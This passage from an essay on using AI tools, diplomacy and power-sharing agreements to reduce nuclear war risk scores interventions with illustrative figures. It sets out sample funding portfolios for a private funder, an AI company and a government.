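Cotton-Barratt lists research for leaders, a shared sense of purpose and power-sharing agreements before turning to AI tools. He wants countries to share power as well as the wealth from AI, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake. A government might reject any amount of money if accepting it meant losing all influence over its future.

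Power-sharing also addresses the commitment problem, which his three favourite tools leave mostly unsolved, and the same formula can be used to score it. Suppose a power-sharing agreement would lower the yearly risk by 1 point, and diplomatic work had a 5 per cent chance of bringing it about a year earlier. That work would score 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 before subtracting any harm, twice the score for accountability. These figures are also invented. Still, a funder who compared only AI tools would never consider power-sharing.

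Informal diplomacy has some historical support. Nielsen credits the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed nuclear dangers from the 1950s onwards, with helping to make nuclear treaties possible. It is hard to know how much difference the conferences made, because governments had their own reasons to sign. The history of the test-ban network suggests that political will and technical preparation each achieve less without the other.

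Timing strengthens the case for diplomacy. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), AI may speed up research without similarly speeding up the human and institutional responses that society needs. For example, AI might write the software for an inspection system in a week, but two governments would still need years to gain experience with each other's inspectors. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that people can sometimes leave a task until AI can do it cheaply. These are both reasons to start the slow human work now and delay software that a later model could write in an afternoon.

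They don't justify delaying every tool until after a treaty. Negotiators may refuse a limit that nobody can verify, and a successful trial can show them that verification is possible. It would make sense to fund talks and trials together, and to let the negotiators choose what the trials test.

### Three sample portfolios

A private funder can take risks that a government might avoid, but can't sign a treaty. The shares below are only illustrative. Inspection gets a smaller share than its score might justify, because that score depends heavily on one uncertain guess.

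| Share | Project | Why fund it | When to move the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | AI and satellite checks on missile silos, which scientists from both countries test together | Very valuable if rivals accept it | No influential official on one side will discuss a trial within 18 months |
| 25% | Research for leaders, and private meetings of scientists and former officials | Takes years but can begin now | Nobody involved can reach a decision-maker |
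| 20% | Repairs to volunteer-run software that both countries use | Needs no rival's consent | Companies start paying for the repairs |
| 15% | AI for auditors who already have access to government records | Has few commercial customers | Agencies withhold the records and legislators do not object |
| 10% | Independent tests of negotiation aids and crisis advisers | Could prevent harm at little cost | Buyers ignore the results |

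An AI company has computing power, early access to new models and engineers who know how those models fail. It should probably put most of its effort into checking and repairing the software flaws it has already found, and share the repairs with users in every country. It could reserve a smaller, fixed share of its computing power for outside researchers working on inspection and mediation. When it offers a new model to a defence ministry, it could give diplomats and legislative auditors access at the same time, so that war planners don't get it years earlier. It should not build a private system for one government to predict whether a surprise attack would succeed.

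A government's priorities should be different, because only governments can limit their own weapons or share power with each other. It should put diplomacy first and offer its rival a small inspection trial that either side could stop at any time. Without its rival's agreement, it could also secure its nuclear command network, hire engineers for its foreign ministry, and require someone to check the original evidence behind any AI-assisted report before forces move. It should also pay an independent team to look for ways its favourite tool could make war more likely, and let that team report to the legislature as well as to the ministry that wants to buy the tool.
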